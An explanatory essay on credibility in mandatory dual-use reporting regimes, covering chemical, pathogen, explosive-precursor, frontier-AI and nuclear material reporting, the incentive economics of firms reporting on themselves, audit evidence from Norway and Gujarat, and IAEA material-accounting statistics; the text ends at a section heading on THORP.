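# Mandatory reporting to governments on dual-use technologies, and when the reports can be believed

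## What is a mandatory reporting regime, and what does it mean for its reports to be credible?

Phosgene is a gas that factories use to make plastics and foams, and that armies used as a weapon in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, lists it in Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities but that could also be used in a weapons programme. An American plant that makes more than 30 metric tons of phosgene in a calendar year has to tell the federal government. Under *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations), the plant reports a range, such as 30 to 200 tons or 200 to 1,000 tons, rather than an exact figure. It files a separate forecast if it expects to make more than 30 tons in the coming year.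 The form on the past year is due by 28 February, according to the eCFR's *Deadlines for Submission of Schedule 3 Declarations, Reports, and Amendments*.

Phosgene is a dual-use technology, meaning it has ordinary civilian uses and can also cause mass harm. "Technology" here covers materials and equipment as well as know-how, so the term includes enriched uranium, pathogens, synthetic DNA and, more recently, the largest AI models. A reporting regime is the set of rules on who must report what, to whom and by when, together with the checks and penalties that back them. The recipient is the public body that receives the reports and is responsible for acting on them. For the phosgene plant, the recipient is the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, which publishes the same rule on its website in *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals*.

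### Three kinds of report, at two levels

The plant's yearly form is a declaration, a scheduled report in which an actor states what it holds or does.

An event report is due within a set time after something has gone wrong. Federal rules in the eCFR require such reports from American laboratories that work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on a federal control list. A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately tell federal health or agriculture officials and the police by telephone, fax or e-mail, and send a completed form within seven days. It must report the theft or loss even if the missing material is later recovered.

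A suspicion report warns its recipient that a customer or an order looks dangerous. Shops and wholesalers in the European Union sell chemicals that farmers and tradesmen need but that bombers have also used. The European Commission lists Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 among attacks that used home-made explosives. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) requires a seller to report a purchase within 24 hours of judging it suspicious, even if the seller has refused the sale. The listed warning signs include a buyer who cannot plausibly explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity, will not prove his identity, or insists on paying with a large amount of cash. Makers of synthetic DNA similarly have to decide whether an order is suspicious when it matches part of a dangerous pathogen.

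In all of these examples a firm or laboratory reports to a government. Governments in turn make the same kinds of report to international bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. As the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) sets out, a state sends the agency regular accounting reports on nuclear material, which are declarations. If the state loses more than a specified amount, it must send a special report, which is an event report. A state may also tell the agency what it knows about another state, for instance that it refused to export equipment to that state. This is a suspicion report, and at this level it is voluntary.

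The two levels are connected because a government can declare to an international body only what its firms have told it or what its own inspectors have found. An omission at one factory can therefore make a treaty declaration incomplete even if no one in the government lied.

### Duties, funding conditions and promises

A reporting regime is mandatory when a law requires reports and penalizes failure to report. Between states, a treaty serves as the law, but it binds only the states that have joined it. Penalties vary a good deal. EU member states set their own penalties for breaches of the explosives rules, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers the most powerful AI models, caps the civil penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation. Its duties took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright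 Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

A reporting duty based on public funding is narrower, because it covers only those who take the money. A funding agency can make reporting a condition of a grant, and a laboratory that breaks the condition may lose the grant. If the grant is the only source of the duty, a privately funded laboratory running the same experiment does not have to report it, however dangerous the work.

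A voluntary commitment is a promise to report that the reporter can withdraw without breaking any law. Such promises do yield information. For example, participating states voluntarily contribute to the IAEA's database of smuggled, stolen and otherwise uncontrolled radioactive material. But each reporter decides how much to tell. The California Legislature gave this as a reason for its AI law, finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provided reporting that was "consistent and sufficient". The legislature was arguing for its own bill, and it named no developer and cited no example in the finding. The claim is still plausible, since a firm that writes its own reporting standard will tend to write one it can meet.

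A single statute can mix these arrangements. The California act requires developers to report serious incidents with their most powerful models but only encourages them to report incidents with less powerful ones. It also gives legal force to safety frameworks, which began as promises. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine developers that don't follow theirs.

Governments want these reports because the reporter knows far more than they do. A plant manager can read the gauge on the phosgene tank, while an official in Washington would need an inspector at every plant in the country to learn the same thing. Declarations help a government or treaty body decide where to send the few inspectors it has. Event reports let it respond while a stolen vial is still close by. Suspicion reports let it combine facts that no single reporter has. One shop sees one odd purchase,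 but an office that hears from ten shops may notice the same buyer in all of them. But because a government knows less than the reporter, it is also badly placed to tell whether a report is true.

### Correct and complete

A report is credible when its recipient has good grounds to think it both correct and complete. It is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that the rule required. These criteria come from nuclear inspection, but they apply to any inventory.

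Suppose a firm has 100 drums of a controlled chemical, and the law requires it to declare them all. It keeps 60 in its main warehouse, 25 at its factory and 15 in a rented shed across town. Its declaration lists only the 60 in the warehouse and the 25 at the factory. An inspector who visits both places will find that the counts are correct, but the declaration still omits the 15 drums in the shed.

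The supplier's invoices might help the inspector where a second count would not. Suppose the firm started the year with no drums, the invoices show that it bought 130, and its production log shows that it used 30. Then 100 should remain, but the firm declared only 85. The firm could have hidden the gap by writing 45 in the log instead of 30. Verification therefore means checking a report against evidence that the reporter does not control, such as the inspector's own count or, if the supplier is honest, the supplier's invoices. The log does not qualify because the firm writes it.

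If the firm instead lists all three places but falsely writes 50 for the warehouse, a single visit exposes the false number. Correctness is generally easier to check than completeness, because the declaration lists the places to inspect. To confirm completeness, the inspector would have to rule out every unlisted shed, and that search has no natural end. The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that it cannot give absolute assurance about a state and aims instead for credible assurance. In the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material was found in some states under its inspection, it widened its methods to test completeness as well as correctness. It now compares a state's reports with its own findings, satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. The great majority of the information it uses still comes from the state's reports and the agency's own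 inspection work.

Another difficulty with event reports is that they usually don't include a statement that nothing happened. If a laboratory reports no thefts this year, either nothing was stolen or nobody reported it. Declarations can partly solve this problem. States that have accepted the IAEA's additional protocol, an agreement that widens what they must declare, are expected to write "nothing to declare" under any heading where they have nothing to list. They therefore make an explicit claim that could prove false, instead of leaving a blank.

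Suspicion reports need a different definition of "correct". The seller reports reasonable grounds for suspicion, so a report is correct if it describes the purchase accurately, even if the buyer turns out to be an ordinary farmer. Completeness is harder to judge, because nobody has a list of all the purchases that should have looked suspicious.

### Five points at which a regime can fail

A correct and complete report may still do no good, because credibility concerns only the reports and a regime has other parts. A regime can fail at five successive points, from the wording of the rule to the recipient of the report.

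A declaration can be lawful and complete yet omit something dangerous, because the rule doesn't cover it. The American chemical rule applies its 30-ton threshold to each plant separately, so a site with three plants that each make 25 tons of phosgene can produce 75 tons without declaring any of it. The rule also exempts mixtures in which the chemical makes up less than 80 percent. Thresholds spare small producers paperwork and spare the recipient large numbers of trivial forms. Lists of substances can also become outdated. The EU's lawmakers expected bomb-makers to switch ingredients, so they allowed a member state with reasonable grounds for concern to extend the reporting duty to a substance that is not yet on the EU list. Definitions of reportable events can be just as narrow. In California, the theft of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts in itself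 as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury.

Even where the rule applies, the reporter may not notice that there is something to report. Duties to report an event typically begin when the reporter discovers it. The American laboratory must call "upon discovery" of a loss, and the European seller has 24 hours after becoming suspicious. A laboratory that never counts its vials could therefore lose one without triggering the duty to report. For this reason, both regimes also require reporters to look for problems. Select agent laboratories must keep a current inventory, record who moved material out of storage and when, and explain any discrepancy in writing. European sellers must have procedures for detecting suspicious purchases and must instruct their sales staff in the rules.

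A reporter who notices something reportable may still stay silent for fear of a fine, a scandal or a lost customer. The recipient cannot tell this from a failure to notice, because no report arrives in either case. Better inventories help an honest laboratory that has lost track of what is in its freezer, but they do little about a dishonest one. Dealing with dishonesty requires penalties and insiders who are willing to talk. To help insiders come forward, the select agent rules require laboratories to give staff the contact details of government hotlines that take anonymous reports.

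When a report arrives, the recipient may be unable to check it, and powers of inspection vary widely. US health officials may enter a select agent laboratory without warning and copy its records. A phosgene site that declares more than 200 tons is open to routine inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, but a site that declares between 30 and 200 tons is not. Some states with little or no nuclear material still have a simplified agreement with the IAEA in its original 1974 form, which the agency's board judged in 2005 to be a weakness in the system. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about these states, so it does not vouch for their reports, though the reports may well be true. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* counted 15 such states in 2024.

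The recipient may also believe a report and do nothing with it. Lawmakers tend to write the reporter's duties in more detail than the recipient's. Article 9 of the EU regulation gives a seller 24 hours to report and requires every member state to run a contact point day and night, but it sets no deadline for investigating the report. California's emergency services office must review the incident reports that AI developers file, but it can choose whether to pass them on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

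## When does it pay a firm to report truthfully?

A firm that discovers a breach in its own plant can report it or keep quiet. If the firm cares only about money, it will report when

r ≤ p × F

where r is the cost of reporting, p is the chance that the authorities discover its silence, and F is what that discovery would cost. The product p × F is the expected cost of silence.

The loss from reporting, r, includes more than the fine. A report may bring inspectors who shut a production line for weeks, and customers who hear of it may go elsewhere. The loss from being caught concealing, F, has the same parts, usually in larger amounts, plus the damage of becoming known as a firm that hides things. Slow enforcement shrinks F, because managers give less weight to a penalty that arrives after years in court than to one due this month.

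Suppose a chemical plant loses a drum of a controlled substance. If it reports the loss, it pays a $50,000 fine, loses $250,000 while a line stands idle, and loses $100,000 in orders, so r is $400,000. If it says nothing and the regulator finds out, it pays a $4 million fine and loses $1 million in business, so F is $5 million. But if inspectors visit so rarely that the chance of discovery is 4 percent, silence costs $200,000 on average, half the cost of reporting, so the firm keeps quiet even though the fine for concealment is 80 times the fine for an honest report.

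The regulator could close this gap by raising the chance of discovery to 8 percent or F to $10 million. Raising F has limits, because a firm worth $3 million cannot pay $10 million, and some laws, such as California's AI act, cap the fine. Forgiving the $50,000 fine would work only if the regulator also let the line restart much sooner, because the idle line and lost orders alone cost $350,000.

Many firms report because the law requires it, or because their staff would refuse to hide a loss. The inequality matters for the other firms.

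### A lower penalty for firms that report

The regulator controls at least the fine in r. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell 1994) is the standard analysis of where to set it. In the model, an authority examines a random share of the population and fines the offenders it catches. Kaplow and Shavell then let offenders avoid examination by coming forward and paying a smaller, fixed penalty. If that penalty equals the expected penalty for silence, or falls slightly below it, offenders report. Deterrence stays the same, because anyone considering a breach faces the same expected penalty as before. The authority saves the cost of examining people who have confessed.

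Suppose 100 out of 1,000 firms have broken a rule. The authority examines 10 percent of all the firms at $20,000 each and fines each offender it catches $1 million. It spends $2 million and catches about ten offenders. If it first offers a penalty of $100,000 to any firm that comes forward, all 100 offenders accept. The authority then examines 10 percent of the other 900 firms, which costs $1.8 million. It learns of 100 breaches instead of about ten and spends $200,000 less.

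The authority has to keep examining firms that report nothing, even though in the model none of them has anything to hide. If it stopped, p would fall to zero and firms would have no reason to report. Kaplow and Shavell find that when breaches vary in seriousness, the authority should most often examine firms that claim a clean record, and should not examine those that admit the worst breaches. The saving is smaller when breaches are rarer, falling from $200,000 to $4,000 if two of the 1,000 firms are offenders instead of 100. If the paperwork for collecting each penalty costs more than about $2,200, the scheme in the example loses money.

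The basic model assumes that offenders are indifferent to risk and that an examination always reveals the truth. Relaxing these assumptions does not weaken the case for self-reporting. Kaplow and Shavell show that offenders who dislike risk have a further reason to prefer a certain penalty, and that errors in examination make self-reporting relatively more attractive.

The model's assumption that the authority sets the whole of r matters more. The plant with the missing drum would lose $350,000 by reporting even if the fine were zero, so the regulator would have to pay the plant to come forward, and Kaplow and Shavell note that authorities do not offer such rewards in practice. Some firms also know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught, which Kaplow and Shavell give as one reason why real offenders stay silent. A penalty based on the average p will therefore persuade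 firms that expect to be caught to report, but not those that are best at hiding.

### When it pays not to look

Above all, the model assumes that the firm knows of its own breach. Kaplow and Shavell concede that a firm may not know, for instance because it does not realize that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A firm can also choose not to check whether it is in breach.

Suppose a firm thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it has an undetected breach, and a $30,000 internal audit would settle the question. Following the model, the regulator has set the total cost of reporting a breach at $200,000, which equals the expected loss from staying silent about it (a 4 percent chance of losing $5 million). If the firm audits itself and reports any breach it finds, it expects to pay $40,000 in penalties plus $30,000 for the audit. If it doesn't audit, it expects to pay $40,000.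 When a penalty makes reporting a breach as expensive as staying silent, the firm saves nothing by finding out whether it has one, so the cost of the audit is enough to deter it from looking.

The firm has even less incentive to look if the audit leaves documents that an inspector could find, since these raise p, or if the law punishes knowing concealment more heavily than ignorance. But an audit may also let the firm fix a fault before it causes an accident, and avoiding the accident could easily be worth more than $30,000.

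American firms ran into this problem with environmental audits. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2004) describes how regulators imposed significant fines on firms for violations that the firms' own audits had uncovered and that regulators might never have detected. The best-known case involved Coors in Colorado. Firms called for protection, and several states responded by making audit documents privileged, so opponents could neither demand them nor use them in court. Others proposed immunity for firms that reported and corrected their violations. In 1995 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a policy that offered incentives to firms that police themselves, though some regarded it as only a partial step.

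Privilege makes it safer for a firm to look for its own breaches, but it also lets the firm keep what it finds to itself. Immunity that depends on reporting gets the information to the government, but the penalty for the breach itself is lower. Governments can also make such checks compulsory, as the American rules for pathogen laboratories do by requiring a current inventory. An inspector can then punish a laboratory for lacking a current inventory without first proving that a vial is missing.

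### How much firms and their auditors leave out

Measuring how much firms leave out requires comparing their reports with independent findings from similar firms. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, could do this in Norway, where the environmental agency was starting to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as electronics and toys. From a list of about 2,000 importers, the agency randomly selected some firms for an inspection and others for a self-audit. It used the same form for both groups. In a self-audit the firm filled in the form and mailed it back, while in an inspection an official filled it in at the firm.

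The agency completed 114 inspections and 420 self-audits, mostly between 2008 and 2010. It found at least one violation in 54 percent of the inspections but in only 30 percent of the self-audits. Random selection should have made the true rates about equal, so even if inspectors caught everything, the self-audits missed roughly four violators in every nine. (Telle's text says that self-audits detected violations in "80 percent fewer" firms, but his percentages give 44 percent fewer.)

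The 2012 paper calls this evasive reporting, but Telle (2013) used the milder term "under-reporting" in the abstract of the published article. The milder term fits the evidence better because some firms may have misunderstood the rules, as Telle acknowledges, and the agency did not record how serious each violation was.

Whether an outside auditor makes a firm's reports more truthful depends on who hires him. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit with measurements of their emissions. The plants covered by the experiment below hire and pay their own private auditors. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had independent technicians repeat the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants under this system. The auditors had reported 93 percent of these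 plants as within the limit for suspended particulates, a form of air pollution, but the technicians found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the technicians' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, roughly $480 at the time. Measuring emissions properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often did not take complete measurements. Auditors also had an incentive to report falsely, because an honest reading could lose them the client. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false reading, but almost nobody checked the readings.

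### Making the checks count

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the auditors' incentives. They randomly assigned 473 plants to either the existing system or a new one, which ran for two years.

| | Existing system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant hired its own | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
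| Back-checks | One round at a sample of plants, late in the second year, with no effect on pay | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced, at a median of ten days after the audit |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees according to how well readings matched the back-checks |

Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so better auditors cannot explain the result. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39 percent of particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

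The experiment changed all the elements at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomize that step. They argue that the elements support one another. For example, an auditor who will need the same plant's business next year has a reason to be lenient even when someone checks his readings.

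Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to 0.14 or 0.11.

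Accurate readings mattered to these plants because the Gujarat regulator punished violations. In the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them, and it kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limits. In Norway, by contrast, the agency wrote to a random group of importers to announce that it would audit more firms. Inspections and self-audits later found violations at 41 percent of the firms that received the letter and 33 percent of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Some firms may not have read the letter or believed it. But Telle also points out that the agency usually starts with a warning and punishes only firms that then fail to comply. A firm caught for the first time therefore faces little penalty, so the letter raised p while F stayed close to zero.

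Audits did reduce violations, which turned up in 26 percent of the firms that the agency had audited the year before and 41 percent of the others. The drop was 28 percentage points after an inspection and 12 after a self-audit. Earlier Norwegian enforcement data also show the importance of F. *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle 2004) found that minor violations were common under lax enforcement, while serious ones, which firms could expect the authorities to punish, were less so.

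### Does a confession predict better conduct?

If the firms that report their own violations also run their plants well, a regulator can send its inspectors elsewhere. American regulators seem to have reasoned this way. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that had voluntarily reported violations. The study drew on an EPA programme (Short 2008, an earlier post under the same title) and on facilities subject to the Clean Air Act (Boston College, *Is Voluntary Disclosure a Signal of Effective Self-Policing?*). Firms that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and Toffel and Short concluded that these firms had earned the lighter treatment.

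In an earlier version of the study, from 2008, Toffel and Short found strong evidence that self-policing facilities with clean past records had fewer toxic releases, but no such evidence for those with more troubled histories. If that difference is real, a regulator can learn little from a confession about the facilities that worry it most. The firms also chose whether to report, unlike the Norwegian importers, whom the agency selected at random, so firms that were already improving may have been more willing to come forward.

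A firm could also exploit lighter inspection of those that confess, by admitting a trivial paperwork error to try to keep inspectors away from something worse. In Kaplow and Shavell's model this doesn't work, because only those who admit the most serious breaches escape examination entirely. A confession is also weaker evidence of good character when reporting is mandatory, since the firm may have confessed only to avoid the penalty for not reporting.

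### From pollution to rare catastrophes

These findings concern harms that are frequent and fairly easy to measure, and some will not apply to a stolen pathogen or a diverted bomb ingredient. Norway's agency could detect a gap between inspections and self-audits because about a third of its 534 audits found a violation. If one firm in 10,000 had been in breach, the same effort would most likely have found nothing by either method. A regulator of rare events cannot easily estimate p or tell whether a policy change has made firms report more honestly.

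Back-checks also require something that two teams can measure in the same way. In Gujarat, both teams used the same procedures at the same pipes and chimneys. Tests of AI models may not have a comparable routine measurement, and people also disagree about who should choose the evaluator.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the largest possible fine may be thought of as the offender's wealth, and they assume that it is at least as great as the harm. But an escaped pathogen could do far more damage than any laboratory could pay for. Without this assumption, self-reporting still saves money, but the best policy may be to examine every firm that reports nothing. A regulator also cannot rely on the harm itself to reveal what a firm concealed. A disaster may do so, but a near miss often leaves no trace outside the building, and near misses are the events a government most needs to hear about while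 there is still time to act.

Speed matters more here than in the model, where a report is useful mainly because it saves an inspection. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill may also help to limit the damage. With a stolen pathogen, that benefit could outweigh all the others, which argues for setting r, the fine for a reported breach, well below p × F. But a lower r also weakens deterrence, since in the model people break the rule whenever they gain more than r. A regulator could limit leniency to accidents, which firms do not choose to have, but the lower fine might still lead firms to spend less on preventing them.

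The inequality also applies to governments, but for them F consists of sanctions, lost trade or a hostile response from other states rather than fines, and p depends on inspectors and foreign intelligence. For a government with a secret weapons programme, r includes the probable loss of the programme. If the government considers that loss worse than anything other states would do to it, it will not report truthfully even when discovery is certain.

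## How does nuclear material accounting check a declared inventory?

Detecting whether a government has hidden plutonium starts with bookkeeping. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant chops up the spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium, which can be used in new reactor fuel or a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes.

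The agency's unit for this task is the significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out a bomb. Diversion is the removal of declared material for weapons or for unknown purposes. *Unsafeguardable*, a critique of these inspections, cites the agency's goal of detecting a diversion within one month if the plutonium is already separated from spent fuel.

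### One batch, from the plant to Vienna

Suppose a plant has filled ten cans with plutonium oxide powder, with about 2 kg of plutonium in each. The operator weighs the powder and sends samples to a laboratory, which measures what fraction of the powder is plutonium. Multiplying the weight by this fraction gives the amount of plutonium in grams. If one set of measurements describes all ten cans, the operator can enter them in its ledger as a single batch. It also keeps the raw readings used to calculate the total.

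The ledger covers one material balance area, a space such as a process hall or storeroom where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. The definition comes from INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for its agreements with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state may ask for a separate area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that the accounts depend on measurements at its edges.

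When the cans move from the process hall to the storeroom, the operator records a decrease in one area and an increase in the other. It passes the entries to a national authority, which checks them and reports to the IAEA in Vienna. IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001) sets out three forms for these reports:

- The inventory change report lists each batch that entered or left an area, with a two-letter code for the reason. SD means a shipment within the country, LN a loss through radioactive decay or a reaction in a reactor, and LA an accidental loss or a theft.
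- The physical inventory listing gives what the operator found, batch by batch, when it took stock.
- The material balance report adds up the whole period between two stock-takings for one area.

The first two forms also include a code for the measurement point, according to the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement Code 10* (2017), so an inspector can trace a figure to where the operator took the reading. Another code shows whether the operator measured the batch in this area or copied the figure from an earlier measurement elsewhere.

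The IAEA compares these reports with the plant's own records. It also matches every shipment with a receipt, both within a country and across borders. If a process hall records sending 20 kg and the storeroom measures 19.9 kg on receipt, the shipper/receiver difference is 0.1 kg. This check is stronger when the shipper and receiver are independent, because an operator that runs both can write both entries.

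National systems collect much the same data as the IAEA. In the United States, Part 74 of the nuclear regulations governs domestic accounting, and plants' reports go into a national database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS). Because the United States is a nuclear-weapon state, it opens only designated installations to the IAEA. Part 75 of the regulations (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2003) covers reports to the agency, with separate sections on initial inventories, inventory changes and material status. In the European Union, operators report to the European Commission under the Euratom treaty, and the Commission deals with the IAEA. *Commission Recommendation 2006/40/Euratom* (European Commission, 2006) gives guidelines on the same three reports that the IAEA uses.

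### Material unaccounted for

The material balance report ends with the material unaccounted for, or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the formula as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the opening inventory, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the closing inventory. The part in brackets is what the books say should be there, and PE is what the operator measured. If an area opened the year with 200 kg of plutonium, received 8,000 kg, shipped 7,950 kg and closed with 215 kg, its MUF is 35 kg.

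In a storeroom that holds only sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure points to a mistake or a missing assembly. The same kind of counting works for anything that comes in whole, identifiable units, including computing chips. A reprocessing plant, however, handles liquids and powders. Its MUF is almost never exactly zero, because every measuring instrument is slightly off, some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, and some leaves in waste that is hard to measure. MUF can even be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

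A plutonium balance can contain many small corrections. CNIC's *Data*, a summary of Japan's separated plutonium in 2004, has one set of entries listing 5.9 kg moved into stored waste, 4.3 kg recovered from it, 1.6 kg lost to radioactive decay and 1.0 kg unaccounted for. The unaccounted amount can be much larger. The Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium* reported in 2005 that the Sellafield site in Britain could not account for nearly 66 pounds (30 kg), almost four significant quantities. The UK Atomic Energy Authority called the amount "within international standards" and said it had no evidence of a real loss. Both statements could be true even if someone had taken 8 kg.

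### How much could go missing unnoticed

Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the combined measurement error in its annual balance has a standard deviation of 1 percent of that amount, or 80 kg. If nothing is missing, the material unaccounted for (MUF) will vary around zero and be within 80 kg of it in about two years out of three.

Inspectors have to choose the MUF at which they raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. If someone removes 8 kg, MUF scatters around 8 kg instead of zero, and the chance that it exceeds the threshold is about 6 percent, compared with 5 percent when nothing is missing. Inspectors can barely detect a loss of this size with this test. For a 95 percent chance of an alarm, the loss would have to be 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold, or about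 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

The 1 percent figure comes from the IAEA glossary, which lists it as the expected uncertainty of a balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant and gives 0.2 percent for a uranium enrichment plant. But the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) says that the agency set these values in the 1970s and has not revised them, and that they reflect what operators could do several decades ago.

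The same document gives newer values for single measurements, based on paired readings by operators and inspectors. For a tank of dissolved fuel, the expected uncertainty in the volume is 0.12 percent at a new plant and 0.36 percent at an older one. Sampling contributes about 0.36 percent. Measuring the plutonium in the sample contributes another 0.28 to 0.42 percent by the usual method, in which the laboratory mixes in a known amount of a rare isotope and compares the sample's plutonium with it. The combined uncertainty for one tankful is about 0.5 to 0.7 percent, because errors of this kind combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

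Over a year, the random part of that error shrinks, because some readings are high and others low, and the plant averages hundreds of tankfuls. Systematic errors don't cancel this way, because a gauge that reads 0.1 percent high in January may still read 0.1 percent high in December. If the systematic errors in the new plant's tank measurements stayed constant all year, they would come to about 0.3 percent, or 24 kg on 8,000 kg. This figure is optimistic because it leaves out all errors in measuring the plant's products, waste and closing inventory.

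| Balance | Standard deviation | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, 1% error, 5% false alarms | 80 kg | 132 kg | 6% | 263 kg |
| Annual, 1% error, 1% false alarms | 80 kg | 186 kg | 1% | 318 kg |
| Annual, 0.3% error, 5% false alarms | 24 kg | 39 kg | 9% | 79 kg |
| Monthly, 1% error, 5% false alarms | 6.7 kg | 11 kg | 33% | 22 kg |

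The second row uses the false-alarm rate that the IAEA glossary gives as an example, which makes detection harder. One percent probably overstates the error at a modern plant, but the better figure is still too high for the annual balance to detect an 8 kg loss reliably. Detecting that loss 95 percent of the time with 5 percent false alarms would require a standard deviation of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of throughput. The IAEA expects that accuracy from an electronic balance weighing a single object of up to 20 kg, and no plant could achieve it for a year's flow of radioactive liquid.

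### More frequent balances

The table's last row shows the benefit of drawing up a balance every month. Only about 667 kg passes through in a month, so a 1 percent error is 6.7 kg, and a sudden loss of 8 kg has a one-in-three chance of raising an alarm. The IAEA calls the most developed version of this approach near-real-time accountancy. The operator keeps detailed inventory data and shares them with the agency almost immediately, so inspectors can draw up balances much more often than once a year.

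But the plant cannot empty its pipes every month, so the operator has to estimate the contents of equipment that it cannot measure directly. This adds an error that the table does not include. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) discussed new procedures for this in-process inventory, and warned that automation and remote handling might make the material less accessible to inspectors.

Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46 percent. A thief could also take two-thirds of a kilogram a month instead of 8 kg at once, which brings the chance of an alarm in any one month back down to about 6 percent. Inspectors can add up the MUF over many months to look for a slow loss, but a constant systematic error accumulates at the same rate and is back at 80 kg after twelve months. Monthly balances therefore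 help much more against a sudden theft than against a slow one.

### Samples, seals and cameras

So far we have assumed that the operator's records are truthful and that the thief relies on measurement error to hide the loss. The glossary calls this diversion into MUF. A plant operator could instead take plutonium and keep listing it in the ledger. MUF would then look normal, because the formula uses the operator's false figure for the closing inventory. Inspectors can detect this only by measuring the containers themselves.

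They do not need to measure all of them. If a store holds N containers and a thief would have to empty at least D of them to get 8 kg, the IAEA works out how many to check from

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the chance of missing the theft that the agency is willing to accept. Suppose the store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. The thief must empty at least four. For a 90 percent chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors have to check 44 cans at random, and for a 50 percent chance they have to check 16. The operator must not know in advance which cans they will choose.

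A cleverer thief might take 80 g from every can. Every can would then be short, but by only 4 percent, and a quick radiation check would still find plutonium in it. So inspectors test some containers roughly and others precisely, sending samples from a few to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria or to other approved laboratories. Laboratory analysis of pure plutonium oxide should be accurate to about 0.2 percent or better, enough to reveal a 4 percent shortage. Inspectors can also use the repeated measurements to judge how good the operator's instruments are, as with the back-checks on polluting plants in Gujarat.

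Inspectors seal containers so that they don't have to measure the same ones every year. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but doesn't prevent it. Some seals are simple devices with unique markings, while others run a light signal through a fibre-optic loop and log every opening. Inspectors also have to examine the container itself, since a thief could cut through the back and leave the seal intact. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor for movement while the inspectors are away, and send their data to the IAEA if the state agrees.

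The glossary ranks seals and cameras below measurement. A broken seal may be the result of theft or an accident, so inspectors measure the material again to find out whether any is missing. Seals and cameras are most useful where plutonium stays in place. In the process hall, plutonium moves through pipes, and a camera cannot show whether 100 g or 110 g went through. There the agency relies more on unattended instruments and on checking the operator's measurement system, for instance by having the operator measure a standard whose content the inspectors already know.

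### The leak at THORP

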